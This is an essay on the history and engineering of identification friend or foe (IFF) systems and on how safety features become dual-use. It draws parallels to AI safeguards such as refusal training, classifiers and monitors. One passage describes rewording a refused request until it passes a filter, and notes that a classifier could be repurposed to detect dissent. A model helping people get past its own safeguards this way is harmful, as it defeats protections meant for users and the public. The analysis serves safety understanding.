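# Friendly-fire prevention and the dual use of AI safety features

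## Telling friend from enemy, and what makes a safety feature dual-use

Friendly fire, or fratricide, is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. Armed forces have tried to prevent it with flags, coloured smoke, painted markings and signal lights. Since 1939 they have also had radio systems called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which one craft sends a query and a correct automatic reply from another craft marks it as friendly.

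Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a safety feature designed to keep a weapon from firing at the wrong target. But opponents learned to trigger IFF devices and follow the replies, owners found that the devices could also help them choose targets, and crews came to rely on them too much. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now build safety features into their own systems, which raises the question of how far those features have the same effects.

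Definitions of friendly fire vary slightly. *Who Goes There* (1993), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, counts every case in which troops come under fire from their own side, except purely mechanical failures. The US Army's training command used a narrower definition that required the shooter to believe the target was the enemy. The choice of definition makes little difference to the totals, because equipment failure alone rarely causes an incident. The Pentagon replaced the term with "incorrect targeting" in December 2026, as Frank reported in *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down* (2026), but nearly all of the literature uses "friendly fire".

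### Weapons that reach further than their users can see

Friendly fire is much older than radar. In November 1758 George Washington, then a colonel on the British side, took a hill near Loyalhanna in Pennsylvania from a French force. A second British detachment heard the shooting and came to help. In the dusk and fog, the two groups mistook each other for the French and fired on each other, killing between 13 and 40 men.

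Aircraft made recognition harder. The first aircraft in the First World War carried no national markings. When the British painted the Union Jack on theirs, gunners confused it with the German Iron Cross, so the British changed to coloured circles. But a painted marking only helps a gunner who is close enough to see it. Radar could detect an aircraft at long range, at night and through cloud, but it showed the operator only a blip, which looked much the same for a returning bomber as for an attacking one. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the early developers of radar saw at once that they had created this problem.

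Guided weapons then widened the gap, because many can hit a target far beyond the distance at which the eye, or even an instrument, can tell whose it is. They are also more destructive, so a mistaken first shot is now often fatal, whereas a gunner could once have noticed the mistake and stopped. In 1985 a committee of the US House of Representatives even suggested that buying missiles more slowly could help identification catch up.

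A long-range weapon makes recognition harder, but it can also give its crew time to think. In US tank exercises, friendly fire became less likely as the distance shrank, but rose sharply in the confusion when the tanks were very close. In air-defence training, the crews with the shortest-range guns made the most identification errors, because a jet is almost on top of them before they can fire.

### How much friendly fire there is

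In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 percent, and injured 72 of the 467 who were wounded, or 15 percent. These figures were surprising because military writers had long used a rule of thumb of 2 percent.

The rule of thumb was almost certainly too low. Casualty forms had no category for friendly fire, and during the Vietnam War the military filed such cases under headings like "misadventure". Doctors who looked closely at the wounds found far more. James Hopkins recorded the cause of every wound in his battalion in New Georgia and Burma during the Second World War. In his data, friendly fire accounted for 13 percent of deaths and 14 percent of injuries, even by the Army's narrow definition. On the Pacific island of Bougainville, it accounted for 12 percent of nearly 1,800 casualties surveyed and 24 percent of the 91 dead who were autopsied.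 In Vietnam, according to one survey, just four types of weapon, all almost certainly in American or allied hands, caused 11 percent of US casualties.

Later official figures from Britain are similar. *Ministry of Defence Combat Identification*, a report by the National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending, cites American historical research that attributes 10 to 15 percent of casualties to friendly fire. It also includes an analysis of British army exercises in which about 12 percent of ground engagements could have involved friendly fire.

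These figures don't give a rate of friendly fire for war in general. The medical surveys cover a few units, many of them fighting in jungle, and friendly fire's share of total deaths depends heavily on how many people the enemy kills. If the other 113 American deaths in the Gulf had been 1,130, the same 35 friendly-fire deaths would have been 3 percent of the total. They equal well under 1 percent of the 20,000 or more Iraqi dead. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that by any absolute measure friendly fire was no worse in the Gulf than in earlier wars. Its share was larger because total American deaths were much lower. It was also harder to overlook, because only US tanks fired depleted uranium shells, which leave a detectable trace on whatever they hit.

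### What identification can prove

An IFF system consists of an interrogator, which sends a question, and a transponder on the other craft, which sends the answer. IFF is part of the wider task of combat identification, which the Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines as characterising a detected object accurately enough "to support an engagement decision", meaning a decision whether to fire. The object is usually classed as friend, enemy, neutral or unknown. To make that judgement, people use IFF and whatever they know about where each unit is and where it is heading.

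Knowing where everyone is matters at least as much as identifying the target. In a US Army breakdown of 58 incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, all involving weapons aimed directly at the target, misidentification was the main cause of 26 percent and poor coordination of 45 percent. These categories overlap, since a mistaken attack usually takes several errors in a row. In one computer simulation of land combat, friendly fire disappeared entirely when the modellers assumed either perfect knowledge of everyone's position or perfect identification friend or foe (IFF).

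IFF and painted markings are cooperative methods, meaning they need the target's help. Noncooperative methods rely on what can be detected from the target without its help, such as its radio and radar emissions, its shape on a high-resolution radar, or the way its spinning engine blades alter a radar echo. Cooperative systems tend to be cheaper per vehicle and to work at longer range, but they are of little use until nearly every friendly vehicle has one. A noncooperative system is useful even if only one vehicle has it, and it can sometimes identify an enemy outright. During the Cold War, the type of weapon was often enough to tell friend from enemy, because the two alliances used different equipment. It was not enough in the Gulf War, because Syria, an ally of the United States, had the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and Iraq flew the same French-made aircraft as France.

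Despite its name, "identification friend or foe" (IFF) identifies only friends. A correct reply from a secure system is good evidence that a craft is friendly, but a craft that does not reply may be hostile, neutral, or a friend whose transponder has failed.

The rules of engagement, the orders that set when a force may fire, also determine how it treats contacts it can't identify. In wartime, a US aircraft carrier treats an approaching aircraft as hostile unless the aircraft can show that it is friendly or at least no threat, because a single attacker that gets through could cripple the ship. Fighters defending a wide area with several layers of defence behind them instead hold fire until they have positive evidence of an enemy. Tank crews tend to assume that an unknown is hostile, since the tank that shoots first usually survives.

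An article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association for naval officers, describes the stricter practice as putting the burden of proof on the aircraft. It discusses the US cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew mistook an airliner on radar for an Iranian military aircraft in July 1988 and shot it down, killing all of the roughly 290 people aboard Iran Air Flight 655.

As rules for opening fire become stricter, deaths from friendly fire fall, but the enemy gets more chances to shoot, and past some point total losses rise again. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore thought that eliminating friendly fire entirely was an unrealistic and probably counterproductive goal.

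### The safeguards on AI systems

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. Some safeguards are built into the system. In refusal training, for example, developers train a language model (a program that produces text and can carry out tasks on a computer) to decline certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon. Other safeguards surround the model. Developers use classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories such as harmful and harmless, to filter what goes into a model and what comes out. A monitor checks what a system does during a longer task and can raise an alarm or stop the system. A human approval step makes the system wait for a person's consent before it acts. Developers also test models for dangerous abilities before release, run them in closed computing environments that limit what they can reach, and restrict who may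 use the most capable ones.

A filter, like an air-defence crew, can stop something harmless or let something harmful through. But IFF looks for a sign that an aircraft is friendly, while a filter usually looks for a sign that a request is harmful. A request that passes the filter is much like an aircraft that doesn't reply to IFF, because nobody has established what it is.

### Three ways for protection to turn harmful

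A safety feature is dual-use if it can also contribute to harm. This can happen when an opponent uses it, when its owner uses it for another purpose, or when having it changes how people behave.

At the Battle of Cape Esperance, fought at night in the Pacific in October 1942, a safety feature helped the enemy. The American commander, Admiral Scott, feared that his ships were firing on one another, so he ordered them to cease fire and flash their coloured recognition lights. The Japanese commander, Admiral Goto, had been slow to shoot back because he thought another Japanese force was shelling him by mistake. The lights showed him where the ships were and that they were American. But two months earlier, off Savo Island, the US destroyer *Ralph Talbot* had switched on her lights under Japanese fire and briefly confused the attackers, who worried that they might be hitting one of their own ships.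 How much the lights revealed depended on what the other side already believed. In AI, the counterpart to an enemy who learns from the lights would be someone who treats a filter's refusals as hints and rewords a harmful request until it passes.

An owner whose weapons are restricted to prevent friendly fire wants better identification partly in order to shoot more. During NATO's campaign in Kosovo in 1999, British soldiers could use their Rapier anti-aircraft missiles only in self-defence, because they might have shot down allied aircraft. The UK Ministry of Defence estimated that Rapier was working at 25 percent of its capability, according to Public Finance's *How friendly fire puts weapons out of action* (2002). The Office of Technology Assessment noted more generally that a reliable IFF system might let forces open fire at longer range, since how far away they can identify a target can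 limit how far away they attack it.

Calling this misuse would be odd, because the National Audit Office's *Combat Identification* (2002) presents combat identification as a way to improve combat effectiveness as well as to reduce friendly fire. Whether the extra shooting counts as harm depends on who is being shot at and whether they have been identified correctly. For AI, dual use is more worrying when the second purpose is unrelated to the first, for example if a government used a classifier built to find dangerous requests to find dissenting ones.

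A safety aid can change its users' behaviour in harmful ways even when no one has bad intentions. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that an identification aid with 90 percent reliability is adequate as a last check on top of existing procedures, but disastrous as a replacement for them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a crew using its eyes and common sense recognises 98 of every 100 friendly craft it might fire on, and that a new aid recognises 90 of every 100, with errors unrelated to the crew's own. If the crew holds fire whenever either check identifies a craft as friendly, it will attack 0.2 of every 100 friendly craft. If it stops looking and trusts the aid, it will attack 10, five times the 2 it would have attacked without the aid.

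Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Risk compensation means taking more risk because a protective measure makes an activity safer, or makes it feel safer. For example, a company might release a more capable AI model because it trusts its filters.

The three problems call for different remedies. Encryption can stop an enemy from triggering a transponder, but it has no effect on an owner who wants to fire at longer range or a crew that has stopped looking out of the window. A feature can have all three problems and still prevent more deaths than it causes.

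The history of IFF can suggest hypotheses about AI safeguards, but proving them takes evidence about AI systems and the people who build and use them. One obvious difference is that a friendly aircraft can carry a secret code, while an ordinary chatbot user has no comparable way to show that a request is innocent. The military record is also lopsided. The Office of Technology Assessment admitted that a historian might wince at lessons drawn from a collection of anecdotes, and these anecdotes are mostly about failures, because there was seldom any reason to write down the cases where identification worked and nobody fired.

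## How question-and-answer identification works

On 6 September 1939, three days after Britain entered the Second World War, the Royal Air Force (RAF) sent up fighters in response to a false alarm about a German raid. In what became known as the Battle of Barking Creek, British Spitfires mistook British Hurricanes for the enemy, shot down two of them and killed a pilot. Britain's coastal radar operators had no reliable way to tell British aircraft from German ones. A transponder might have shown controllers on the ground that the supposed raiders were British, but it would not have helped the Spitfire pilots, who had no equipment for querying another aircraft.

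British researchers were already working on the problem. A radar sends out radio pulses and detects their echoes, and a wire half as long as the radio wave resonates with the pulse and strengthens the echo. The coastal radars, called Chain Home, worked at 20 to 30 megahertz (MHz), where the waves are 10 to 15 metres long, so a wire half that length would fit along a fuselage. The researchers mounted such wires on a few test aircraft in 1937, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, or in 1938 by other accounts. A motor-driven switch in the middle of the wire opened and closed, which made the echo grow and shrink in a regular pattern.

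Accounts also differ on how well this worked. The Office of Technology Assessment describes the tests on single aircraft as very successful, but others say the signal appeared only when the aircraft was in certain places and flying in certain directions. Either way, the method would have failed for a formation, because nobody could synchronize the switches and the patterns would have overlapped. The US Navy tried something similar in 1939 with rotating rods on top of a destroyer, but an enemy could easily have copied them.

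As a stopgap, the RAF modified its aircraft radios to send a tone for 14 seconds of every minute. Several ground stations measured the direction of the tone, and staff at a headquarters worked out where the aircraft was. The method, nicknamed "pip-squeak", was usable but needed many people and kept interrupting pilots' conversations with their controllers.

### From a stronger echo to a separate channel

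The first transponder, the Mark I of 1939, amplified each radar pulse it received and sent it back on the same frequency, which made the aircraft's blip on the radar screen much larger. A large aircraft or a formation could also produce a large blip, so a motorised switch turned the transponder on and off to make the blip pulse.

The pilot had to adjust the amplifier in flight. If he turned it too low, no reply reached the radar station, and if he turned it too high, the set amplified its own electronic noise and spread interference across the radar operators' screens. He also had to retune the set by hand as he passed from one radar station to the next, using a card of local frequencies in the cockpit. Pilots forgot, especially in single-seat fighters, and the radar stations got a usable signal only about half the time.

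The Mark II, which the RAF installed widely from late 1940, adjusted its own amplification. Its two aerial wires reduced a Spitfire's top speed by about 2 miles per hour. Motorised gears and cams swept its tuning through three bands every few seconds, so that it would eventually match whichever radar was scanning the aircraft. But the services kept introducing radars on new frequencies, and by 1942 there were almost a dozen versions of the Mark II. No version could respond to every radar, and none could respond to the new microwave radars.

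In 1940, the British engineer Freddie Williams had proposed giving identification its own frequency band, so that transponders would no longer answer the radar itself. In the Mark III, which came into use in 1942 and 1943, a separate transmitter beside the radar sent a question with each radar pulse. The transponder only had to cover one band, 157 to 187 MHz, whatever radar was in use. The radar station needed a second transmitter and receiver, which is why engineers still call this arrangement secondary radar. The station could also show the replies on a separate line of the screen, so longer and more varied signals did not hide other aircraft.

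The Allies were anxious to keep the sets secret, so many contained a small explosive charge in case of capture. Its switch was next to the power switch, and pilots blew up their own sets so often that technicians eventually secured the charge's switch with thin wire.

The Mark III received and replied on the same frequency, so one aircraft's reply could set off a neighbouring aircraft's transponder. The US Naval Research Laboratory had avoided this in its Mark IV design by using separate frequencies for questions and replies. The Mark IV saw little use, but the wartime Mark V also separated the two, with questions at 1,030 MHz and replies at 1,090 MHz. Military and civilian transponders still use both frequencies.

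### Coded replies and civilian air traffic control

The Mark X, introduced in the early 1950s, used two pulses for each question, and the gap between them determined what kind of answer the transponder gave. Each kind of question is called a mode. Mode 1 has a gap of 3 microseconds (millionths of a second), Mode 2 has a gap of 5 and Mode 3 has a gap of 8.

At first the replies were simple, but engineers soon added a code that could distinguish one aircraft from another. Two framing pulses mark the beginning and end of the reply, and between them are twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse. That gives 2¹², or 4,096, possible replies. Operators read each reply as four digits from 0 to 7. Each digit has three slots, worth 4, 2 and 1, so pulses in the slots for 4 and 1 make a 5. An aircraft that replies 7700 is reporting an emergency.

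The framing pulses are 20.3 microseconds apart because of a faulty batch of parts. According to an oral history that the Office of Technology Assessment collected at the Naval Research Laboratory, the designers wanted slots of 3 microseconds, but the parts produced slots of 2.9, and the designers used them anyway. The framing pulses are seven of these slots apart. A signal format is very hard to change once thousands of sets depend on it. From the Mark X onwards, a Mark number refers to a format of this kind more than to any particular piece of equipment.

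The US and its allies released the Mark X format for civilian use in 1953. Civil aviation took it up faster after December 1960, when two airliners collided over New York and killed 136 people, partly because controllers could not tell which aircraft was which. Civilian Mode A is the same as military Mode 3. Another question, Mode C, gets the aircraft's altitude, which ordinary ground radar cannot measure.

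So many aircraft came to use the system that their replies began to overlap. If one aircraft is a distance *d* farther from the radar than another, the question takes longer to reach it and its reply takes longer to return, so the two replies arrive 2*d*/*c* apart, where *c* is the speed of light. Each reply lasts 20.3 microseconds, so two replies will overlap if *d* is less than about 3 kilometres and both aircraft are in the radar's beam. (The figure of 6 kilometres sometimes given counts only the reply's journey.) This can happen even when the aircraft are in no danger of colliding, since one can be far above the other.

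Mode S (the S stands for "select") solves this by giving every aircraft a permanent number and addressing questions to one aircraft at a time. The number has 24 binary digits, enough for more than 16.7 million aircraft. The US armed services disliked the permanent numbers, because anyone who recorded them over months could learn how often a particular aircraft went in for maintenance or flew to a forward base. One remedy was to give the military a block of numbers to shuffle among its aircraft.

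### Checking who is asking

The Mark X transponder replied to anyone who sent two pulses with the right gap, which could give away an aircraft's position in wartime. The British had exploited the same weakness in German transponders with a device called Perfectos, and the Americans later did so in North Vietnamese ones with equipment known as Combat Tree.

The US began work on an encrypted question in 1954. The result was Mode 4, the main addition in the Mark XII system, which came into service during the 1960s and early 1970s. Both the interrogator and the transponder contain a small cipher computer, and a technician loads the same secret key into each. An exchange then goes as follows:

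1. A radar detects an aircraft, and the interrogator sends a challenge in the same direction. The challenge has four pulses to synchronise the receiver, followed by up to 32 pulses of encrypted data.
2. The transponder's computer uses the key to test whether the challenge is genuine. If it isn't, the transponder stays silent.
3. If the challenge is genuine, the transponder sends three pulses after one of 16 possible delays. The challenge determines which delay is correct.
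4. The interrogator, which has the same key, checks the delay and marks the aircraft on the screen as a friend.

The delay makes a reply harder to fake. An impostor who picks a delay at random will be right one time in 16. If each challenge calls for an unrelated delay, he will be right five times in a row about once in a million attempts. The delay also confuses an eavesdropper trying to work out the aircraft's distance from the timing of its reply, since each microsecond of unknown delay corresponds to about 150 metres of range. An enemy with two or more direction-finding stations can still locate the aircraft once it has replied, because the delay does not hide the direction the reply comes from.

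Even with encryption, an enemy who cannot compose a valid challenge can record one and play it back, and the transponders will answer for as long as the key is in force. He can also guess, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought that the electronics of the early 1990s could send scores of guesses per second. Changing the key often defends against these attacks but takes a great deal of work.

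### The burden of keys

Mode 4 keys changed about once a day. Each new key had to reach every ship, aircraft and missile battery in the area before the change, and stay secret on the way. If the enemy obtained one copy, the whole system was insecure until everyone had a new key. Mark XII crews worked from printed keys and set the values mechanically in the equipment. Some front-line US units in Europe, including air defence units, complained that handling the keys was so onerous that it hindered proper training with IFF. The keys were classified only "confidential", the lowest standard US level, and the Office of Technology Assessment suspected that the users' perception and lack of motivation were part of the problem. Whatever the reason, a crew that rarely practises with a system will be slow or clumsy with it in combat.

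Allies add another difficulty, because they need the keys too. The US can shut out a former ally by changing the keys, but that country will still know how the equipment works, and if it keeps the equipment, it can generate keys for its own forces.

Noncooperative identification also depends on secrecy. It needs a library of what each aircraft looks like to a sensor, and an enemy who obtained the library could learn which features to disguise.

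In the late 1960s, the US Navy flew a system that reduced the work by changing its codes automatically, too quickly for an enemy to record and reuse them. The planned Mark XV would have changed codes about once a second. Each computer would have started from a "seed" key and calculated the later codes itself, which required thousands of clocks around the world to agree. The Mark XV would also have spread its signals over a wide range of frequencies to make them harder to intercept or jam. The Pentagon cancelled it in December 1990 because of its complexity and cost. US forces needed at least 17,000 sets and could not have afforded to equip everyone.

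### Mode 5

Mode 5 eventually provided much of what the Mark XV was meant to provide. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered a replacement for Mode 4 in 1995, and NATO made Mode 5 its standard in 2002. According to the defence magazine European Security & Defence, Mode 5's codes depend on the time of day and change every few seconds, so a recorded challenge is soon useless. Its encrypted replies can include the aircraft's identity and satellite-navigation position. A manufacturer and a consultant told the magazine that Mode 5 works at longer range than Mode 4, and the consultant added that Mode 4 had trouble with distant aircraft in close formation.

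| Mode | Question | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two pulses, 3 microseconds apart | Short military code, such as the type of mission |
| 2 | Two pulses, 5 microseconds apart | Four-digit code for a particular military aircraft |
| 3, or civilian A | Two pulses, 8 microseconds apart | Four-digit code for air traffic control |
| C (civilian) | Two pulses, 21 microseconds apart | Altitude |
| S (mainly civilian) | Addressed to one aircraft | Identity, altitude and short messages |
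| 4 | Encrypted challenge | Three pulses after a variable delay |
| 5 | Encrypted challenge tied to the time of day | Encrypted identity and position |

Mode 5 and Mode 4 are incompatible, so air forces had to fit new equipment. A joint trial off the US East Coast, which Pentagon testers assessed in 2014, found faults that required more tests, and the changeover also had problems with key management and older hardware. NATO withdrew its certification of Mode 4 on 30 June 2020. In early 2022, when European Security & Defence asked when all members would have Mode 5, NATO said it would be "premature" to give a date. NATO had converted its own radar aircraft, but each country was responsible for converting its own forces. Some countries outside the alliance, including India and South Africa, were still using Mode 4.

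### How an exchange can fail

Even with good encryption, a question-and-answer system can give no answer or a wrong one, for several technical reasons:

- The transponder is broken, badly adjusted or damaged in battle. A faulty IFF system was part of the reason why a US Patriot missile shot down an RAF Tornado in March 2003 and killed both crew members.
- The crew has switched it off. Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had done so over enemy territory in Vietnam, for fear that a challenge from either side would give them away.
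- The crew has selected the wrong mode or dialled the wrong code.
- The key has expired, or nobody has loaded the new one. In a system that depends on the time of day, a clock that has drifted too far has the same effect.
- The two sides have incompatible equipment, such as a Mode 5 interrogator and a transponder that has only Mode 4.
- Replies overlap, or so many interrogators are at work that the transponder cannot answer them all. Aerials also leak some energy sideways and can set off transponders outside the main beam. Many interrogators therefore send an extra pulse in every other direction, and a transponder that receives this pulse more strongly than the question does not reply.
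- An enemy jams the signal. Military users considered the Mark XII easy to jam.
- An enemy passes as a friend, by sending a recorded or guessed reply or by staying so close to a real friend that the operator credits him with the friend's answer. In July 1940 German bombers needed no electronics for this: they joined formations of RAF bombers on their way home.

A false friend can get an enemy through the defences. The other faults mostly leave a friendly aircraft looking like an unknown one.

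### Why nearly everyone must carry it

Incompatible equipment was a problem even when the systems were new. During a month around the Allied landings at Salerno in September 1943, the British cruiser *Delhi* picked up replies from five types of IFF set, and many friendly aircraft showed no IFF at all.

Partial coverage gives poor protection because the shooter can identify a friendly target only if both have a working set. If a share *p* of a force has sets that can both question and answer, and the sets are spread at random, the probability that two friendly units meeting by chance both have one is *p* × *p*. With half the force equipped, the system works in a quarter of such meetings. At 90 percent, it works in 81 percent. Giving half the force a noncooperative sensor would cover half the meetings, because only the shooter needs one.

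Commanders can get more use from a limited number of sets by giving them to units that are likely to meet than by handing them out at random. But a set only works with other equipped units, so the first buyers still get little for their money, which makes it tempting to cancel the system before it becomes useful. The US Army's attempt to bring question-and-answer identification to land combat roughly followed this pattern.

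### Identification on the ground

Tanks had no question-and-answer system in the 1991 Gulf War. Crews marked their vehicles with an inverted V in tape or paint that showed up in infrared viewers, and some troops used Budd Lights, small blinking infrared lamps. The lamps were invisible to the naked eye but visible through night-vision goggles, which anyone could buy by mail for about a thousand dollars. The lamps also did not show up in the thermal sights that US tank crews used to aim. A heated metal sheet that rotated on a short mast did show up in those sights, but the tank's exhaust could hide it from some angles.

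After the war the Army tested several proposals in the Texas desert and chose the Battlefield Combat Identification System, which used very short radio waves called millimetre waves. These pass through dust and smoke that would stop a laser, and a small aerial can focus them into a narrow beam. Major Henry Larsen of the US Army explains in *Fratricide* (1995) that when a gunner measured the distance to a target with his laser, the system automatically sent a challenge in the direction the gun was pointing. The beam reached about 1.3 degrees to either side, which made it nearly 90 metres wide at a range of 2 kilometres.

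The gunner got one of three results. "Friend" meant a reply had come from the right direction and distance. "Possible friend" meant the direction matched but the distance did not, and no reply meant "unknown". The Army required the whole exchange to add less than a second, because good crews fire within six seconds of spotting a target. The system had a performance rate of 90 percent. But in close fighting, a gunner aiming at an enemy might get a friendly signal from another vehicle in the beam. The system also did not work with fixed-wing aircraft or the Mark XII.

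The Army originally planned to buy 1,520 sets for $100 million. Larsen counted 3,977 tanks, guns, helicopters and other weapon systems that might need one in a typical corps of three heavy divisions. The planned order would have covered 38 percent of them. Because both parties to a meeting need a set, sets spread at random would work in about 15 percent of chance meetings. Congress doubted that the system would fit into the Army's later plans, and the order shrank to 200 sets for $25 million. Spread through the same corps, 200 sets would work in about one chance meeting in 400. Larsen argued for restoring the original number and giving the sets first to units on high-risk operations, such as those where friendly forces converge.

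Auditors repeatedly questioned whether the Army could afford the system. In *Combat Identification Systems* (1995), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, put the cost of equipping 6,400 vehicles at $250 million to $300 million and warned that the Army might never fully field the system. The GAO also criticised a plan to buy 115 more sets for a trial, at about $200,000 each, when the Army needed only 45 of them. The Pentagon's inspector general later recommended halting production until the Army could show that the system was affordable, Inside Defense reported. GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* (2001) put the expected cost of developing, fielding and maintaining the Army's cooperative systems at more than $1 billion.

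The Army ended the programme that year, along with 16 others, to free money for a new generation of forces, according to StrategyPage's *Procurement* (2001). *Army RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2003) shows no development money for the system in 2002 or 2003. It includes a $3 million request for 2004 to transfer the technology to Future Combat Systems, a planned family of vehicles that the Pentagon cancelled in 2009. The development budget totalled about $126 million.

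When US-led forces invaded Iraq in March 2003, nearly all their vehicles carried a much simpler means of identification, panels covered in a material that gives off little heat radiation. Each panel appears in a thermal sight as a cool, dark patch against the warm vehicle. The panels need no keys or power, and anyone with a thermal sight can see them, including the enemy.

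## When an opponent triggers the reply

An enemy who can trigger an aircraft's transponder learns where the aircraft is and which side it belongs to, often from much farther away than he could see it. British night fighters used German transponders this way in 1944, and American fighters used North Vietnamese ones in 1972.

The reply carries a long way because the aircraft transmits it afresh. A radar pulse spreads out as it travels, weakening with the square of the distance, and the echo weakens in the same way coming back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of the distance. A transponder sends its reply at full power, so the reply weakens only on the return journey. If the distance doubles, an echo becomes 16 times weaker and a reply only 4 times weaker.

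### Perfectos and the German night fighters

The Luftwaffe introduced its FuG 25a transponder in 1941 so that its radar stations could recognise German aircraft. Before take-off, ground crew inserted two keys, each of which set one of about 1,000 possible patterns of ten on-or-off elements. A switch in the aircraft selected which key to use. When a Freya, the German long-range warning radar, pointed at the aircraft, the transponder sent the selected pattern as a kind of Morse code, which the radar operator heard through headphones. The codes changed every day.

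The daily code made it hard for a British aircraft to pass as German, but the set could not check who was sending the pulses it received, and it replied to any that resembled a Freya's. A British pursuer could ignore the code, because any aircraft that replied to such pulses was almost certainly German. He could locate it from the direction of the reply and the time the reply took to arrive. For example, a reply that arrived 100 microseconds after he sent a pulse put the aircraft about 15 kilometres away.

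British engineers learned how the set worked from captured examples. One came from a German pilot who crashed into the English coast while showing off with aerobatics just offshore. His transponder landed undamaged in a bush.

The British first exploited the set from the ground. In early 1944 the Luftwaffe was sending raids of about sixty aircraft against England, led by a few pathfinders that dropped flares. German ground stations guided the pathfinders using their transponder replies, so the sets had to stay on over enemy territory. Rennie Whitehead, who had led the design of the British Mark III transponder, suggested modifying British radars to trigger the German sets. The pathfinders then stood out from every other aircraft on the radar screen, and controllers could direct Mosquito fighters to them. The Mosquitos reportedly shot down half of the pathfinders.

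Perfectos, which Mosquitos carried from the summer of 1944, put the questioning equipment in the fighter itself. It triggered the German set in step with the Mosquito's own radar pulses and added a blip to the radar screen that showed the crew a German night fighter's direction and range. An earlier British device, Serrate, could detect a German fighter's radar but gave no range. In March and April 1945, Allied pilots also used the method to find and shoot down several Me 262 jets.

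German night-fighter losses rose sharply in late 1944. The Luftwaffe soon suspected the transponder and told crews to leave it off until they approached their bases, where German anti-aircraft guns could easily hit a slow, low aircraft that gave no reply. The tired crews often forgot to switch it back on. German guns shot down some of them, and as these incidents mounted, the gunners became more hesitant to fire.

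Perfectos was only part of the trouble with the FuG 25a. German gunners already distrusted the device, which was so complicated that it often failed, and by 1943 pilots feared that the Allies were tracking its signals. The RAF also had other ways of finding night fighters, so it is hard to know how many of the losses in 1944 were due to Perfectos.

### Combat Tree and the North Vietnamese MiGs

North Vietnamese fighter pilots depended on ground controllers, who tracked them on radar and gave them second-by-second instructions. The pilots' MiGs carried transponders so that the controllers and missile crews could distinguish them from American aircraft.

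The United States first triggered these transponders from large radar aircraft. *College Eye* (1968), an official US Air Force report, says the service's EC-121s had an "Enemy IFF Interrogator System" by September 1967. It doesn't measure how much the equipment helped, because nobody had thoroughly studied the aircraft's effectiveness. Hankins (2019), in *#AirWarVietnam*, credits an experimental EC-121 called Rivet Top with a direct part in 13 of the 20 MiG kills that American forces claimed while it was in use. But its crew also listened to North Vietnamese radio conversations, so these kills don't show what triggering the transponders achieved by itself.

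Combat Tree put similar equipment in the F-4 Phantom, a two-seat fighter. Anderegg and Harmer write in *The Shootdown of Trigger Four* that a "handful" of Air Force Phantoms had it by 1972. Like Perfectos, it sent a signal that triggered the MiG's transponder and picked up the coded reply, according to Weapons and Warfare, a popular-history site.

Phantom crews badly needed a way to identify distant aircraft. Their radar-guided Sparrow missile could reach targets more than ten miles away, but they had largely stopped firing it at aircraft they could not see, for fear of hitting other Americans. A pilot is unlikely to spot another aircraft by eye beyond 2 or 3 nautical miles (about 4 to 6 kilometres), according to CSBA, a US defence think tank. A contributor to the online forum thread *QRC-248 and Combat Tree AN/APX-81* puts Combat Tree's range at 50 to 60 nautical miles (about 90 to 110 kilometres),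 perhaps twice the distance at which the Phantom's own radar usually picked up a MiG. The figure is plausible, since a reply fades more slowly with distance than a radar echo, but it comes from enthusiasts, not an official test.

According to Weapons and Warfare, on one mission in May 1972 Combat Tree confirmed to a flight of Phantom crews that the aircraft on their radar were hostile. Three of the crews could lock on and ready their Sparrows without first flying close enough to identify the aircraft by sight.

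Such opportunities produced few long-range kills. CSBA counts only two confirmed kills from beyond visual range in the whole war, despite the large claim in the title of TacAirNet's *How Combat Tree Made the F-4 Phantom II the Deadliest Fighter* (2017). Combat Tree could show that a MiG was ahead, but not that the sky around it was free of American aircraft. Anderegg and Harmer describe how hard that was to confirm, because Navy and Air Force fighters arrived from different directions and used different radio frequencies, and flights often got separated in bad weather.

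The two kills probably understate the equipment's value, since a crew that knows where the MiGs are can choose how to approach them before a close fight. CSBA also thinks the Phantom's ability to fire from long range, though seldom used, changed North Vietnamese tactics and made the MiG pilots less effective.

The biggest documented improvement came with a different system, Teaball. In June and July 1972, when some Phantoms already had Combat Tree, the Air Force's Phantoms shot down 8 MiGs and the Air Force lost 13 of its own planes. In August it started Teaball, a control centre in Thailand that combined radar data with intercepted North Vietnamese communications and warned American pilots by radio. From then until October, the Phantoms shot down 21 MiGs for 6 losses. Hankins attributes 13 of those kills directly to Teaball's directions and notes that 5 of the 6 losses happened while it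 was out of order. These totals are weak evidence about the few crews who had Combat Tree, but they make it hard to give that device the main credit for the Air Force's recovery.

North Vietnamese pilots tried to escape Teaball's tracking by switching off their transponders. This cut them off from their ground controllers, who had been their main advantage, and put them at risk from their own anti-aircraft missiles. If they warned the missile sites by radio, Teaball's operators could detect the call. Hankins describes friendly fire as a risk and gives no count of MiGs lost to it, so the evidence that switching off led to friendly fire is stronger for Germany than for North Vietnam.

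### Why crews switch off, and what would let them stay on

In both wars, an enemy exploited the transponder's signal, so crews turned it off and the risk of friendly fire returned. To prevent this, a transponder has to verify that a query comes from its own side before replying, as American sets with Mode 4 encryption did.

A safeguard can fail because its users believe an enemy is exploiting it, even if no enemy has done so yet. German pilots worried about their transponders a year before Mosquitos carried Perfectos, and American pilots over Vietnam switched theirs off because they suspected the enemy could exploit them.

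Switching the set off is sometimes the right choice. Suppose, as an invented example, that a crew flying with the set on has a 2 percent chance of being shot down by a pursuer who triggers it, and a crew coming home with the set off has a 5 percent chance of being shot down by friendly guns. The best plan is to fly with the set off and switch it on near the base, assuming there are no pursuers there. If one crew in five forgets to switch it on, the average risk is 1 percent, half the risk of leaving it on throughout. If half the crews forget, the average risk is 2.5 percent, and the order to switch off increases losses. So the German order may have been sensible even though it led to friendly fire. Whether it was depends on how often crews forgot and how many enemy aircraft escaped because gunners had become hesitant.

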